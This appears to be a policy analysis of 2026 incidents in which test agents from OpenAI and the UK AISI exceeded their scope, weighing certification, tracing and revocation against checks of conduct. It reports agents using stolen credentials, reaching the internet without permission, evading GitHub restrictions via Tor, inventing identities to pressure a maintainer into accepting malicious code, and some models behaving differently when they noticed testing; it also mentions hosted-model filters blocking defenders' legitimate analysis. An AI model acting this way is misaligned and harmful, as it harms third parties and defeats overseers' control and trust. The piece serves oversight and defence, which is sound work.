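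Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using monitoring software that uses a language model to help sort security alerts. The agents took roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the last came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

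OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board |
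| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the package store to communicate and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led to evidence that someone had taken control of the package store | It took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
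| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the store's credentials | It began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Access checks at outside providers did little to prevent the attack. Hugging Face's login system accepted the agents' credentials because they were genuine. The agents also used an exposed credential to store material in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They took over an application that ran on the cloud platform Modal and required no login. Limits on what each credential could do were more useful. One GPT-5.6 agent got into a Hugging Face server, but the system blocked its attempts to reach more sensitive information.

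### The institute's 122 test runs

Later in July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do the same elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules,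 though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Someone else who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided thanks to human vigilance.

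AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, up to three days after the first unauthorised action. It had no monitoring designed for watching the test live.

GitHub's access controls helped only indirectly. The agent got around some of GitHub's network restrictions by using Tor, which made it conspicuous to AISI. GitHub later confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. It also helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

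### Checking origin and checking conduct

A check of origin establishes who is responsible for an agent, while a check of conduct examines what it is doing. Registration and agent identifiers mainly support checks of origin, but the agents in both incidents had reputable operators. OpenAI would probably hold any certificate an AI company could get, and it was already a Hugging Face customer. AISI is the kind of body a government might ask to test models for certification. If Hugging Face or GitHub had asked these agents for proof of origin, valid proof would have given them access.

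Certifying the models would not have helped much either. Hadfield's register requires developers to disclose a model before deploying it, so it might never have included OpenAI's internal research model. It would have included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the entry would mostly have covered the version customers use. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal customer software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A certificate that is accurate for the commercial version could therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a laboratory with its safeguards off.

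Certification also depends on a model behaving the same when nobody is testing it. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no sign that models had deliberately underperformed. In a few cases, though, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently.

In July, scrutiny of the agents' conduct exposed or stopped them. Hugging Face's software detected unusual activity, AISI's monitoring detected the Tor traffic, and the maintainer judged the code on its merits. None of these checks required knowing who operated the agent, or even that it was an AI.

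Checks of conduct usually work only after an agent has started doing something wrong, and someone has to act on the result, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June. The checks can also wrongly block defenders. When Hugging Face urgently needed to analyse the attack, the safeguards of hosted models blocked its work because the evidence contained real attack commands, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Registering as a security team would have helped only if the AI companies had agreed to relax their filters for registered defenders.

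A provider can combine the two kinds of check, for example by letting an identified agent read public files but reviewing any changes it tries to make. The provider can also revoke credentials that have leaked online and limit what new accounts can do. These precautions also work against human thieves, so the provider doesn't have to determine whether a visitor is an AI agent.

### What tracing and revocation could have added

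Tracing would have been more useful than certification. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the network name of OpenAI's package store in its investigation.

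A reliable identifier could have shortened this by about a week. That would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped the agents' attacks on its own systems, which continued until 19 July. However, an identifier works only if it accompanies the agent's requests. These agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI hadn't intended and used other people's credentials, so their requests would probably have lacked an identifier.

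Revocation would have added less, because Hadfield's off-switch works by making customers stop using a model, and the research model had no customers. Only OpenAI could stop it. The company reported that it had shut down the whole model family by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A registration law would be useful in such a case only if it let the authority order the developer itself to stop running a model and required the developer to know where all the copies are.

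A regulator could revoke the registration of every OpenAI model, but this would cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack. Revoking a single agent's identifier would be more precise, but the attack could easily continue without that agent. In AISI's tests, later agents picked up what an earlier one had left behind, so the regulator would have to revoke the identifiers of every agent in the same test.

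The threat of revocation could still change how developers behave. OpenAI has a great deal of income to lose, unlike the agents, which had none and were pursuing a test score. If a company could lose its right to sell a model for ignoring an alert, its on-call staff would have a stronger reason to stop a suspicious test.

### Agents with no operator

There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI system keeping itself running without an operator. The July agents had some of what this would require. They obtained other people's credentials and ran commands on other people's machines, and they needed little money because they used stolen access and public services. But the model behind them ran on OpenAI's computers, and once OpenAI stopped it, nothing was left to direct further actions.

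An agent built on an open-weight model would not have this weakness. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If the half-year lag in hacking skills holds, that could happen in early 2027. The largest open models need a server with about eight advanced processors, so an agent using one would be hard to hide on stolen office computers. Cloud companies and the owners of large servers are therefore in the best position to notice it.

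It is also unclear how often agents exceed their instructions without anyone noticing. In August OpenAI disclosed that in May, during a separate test from the one behind the July attack, its agents had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials and set up a small application on the platform. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside testing, or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

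An agent with no operator would be even harder to count, because no developer would have logs of what it did. If it paid its bills and attacked nobody, a cloud company would probably see it as an ordinary small customer. Cloud companies could get a rough idea of whether such customers exist by asking a random sample of accounts that run large models to show that a person controls them.
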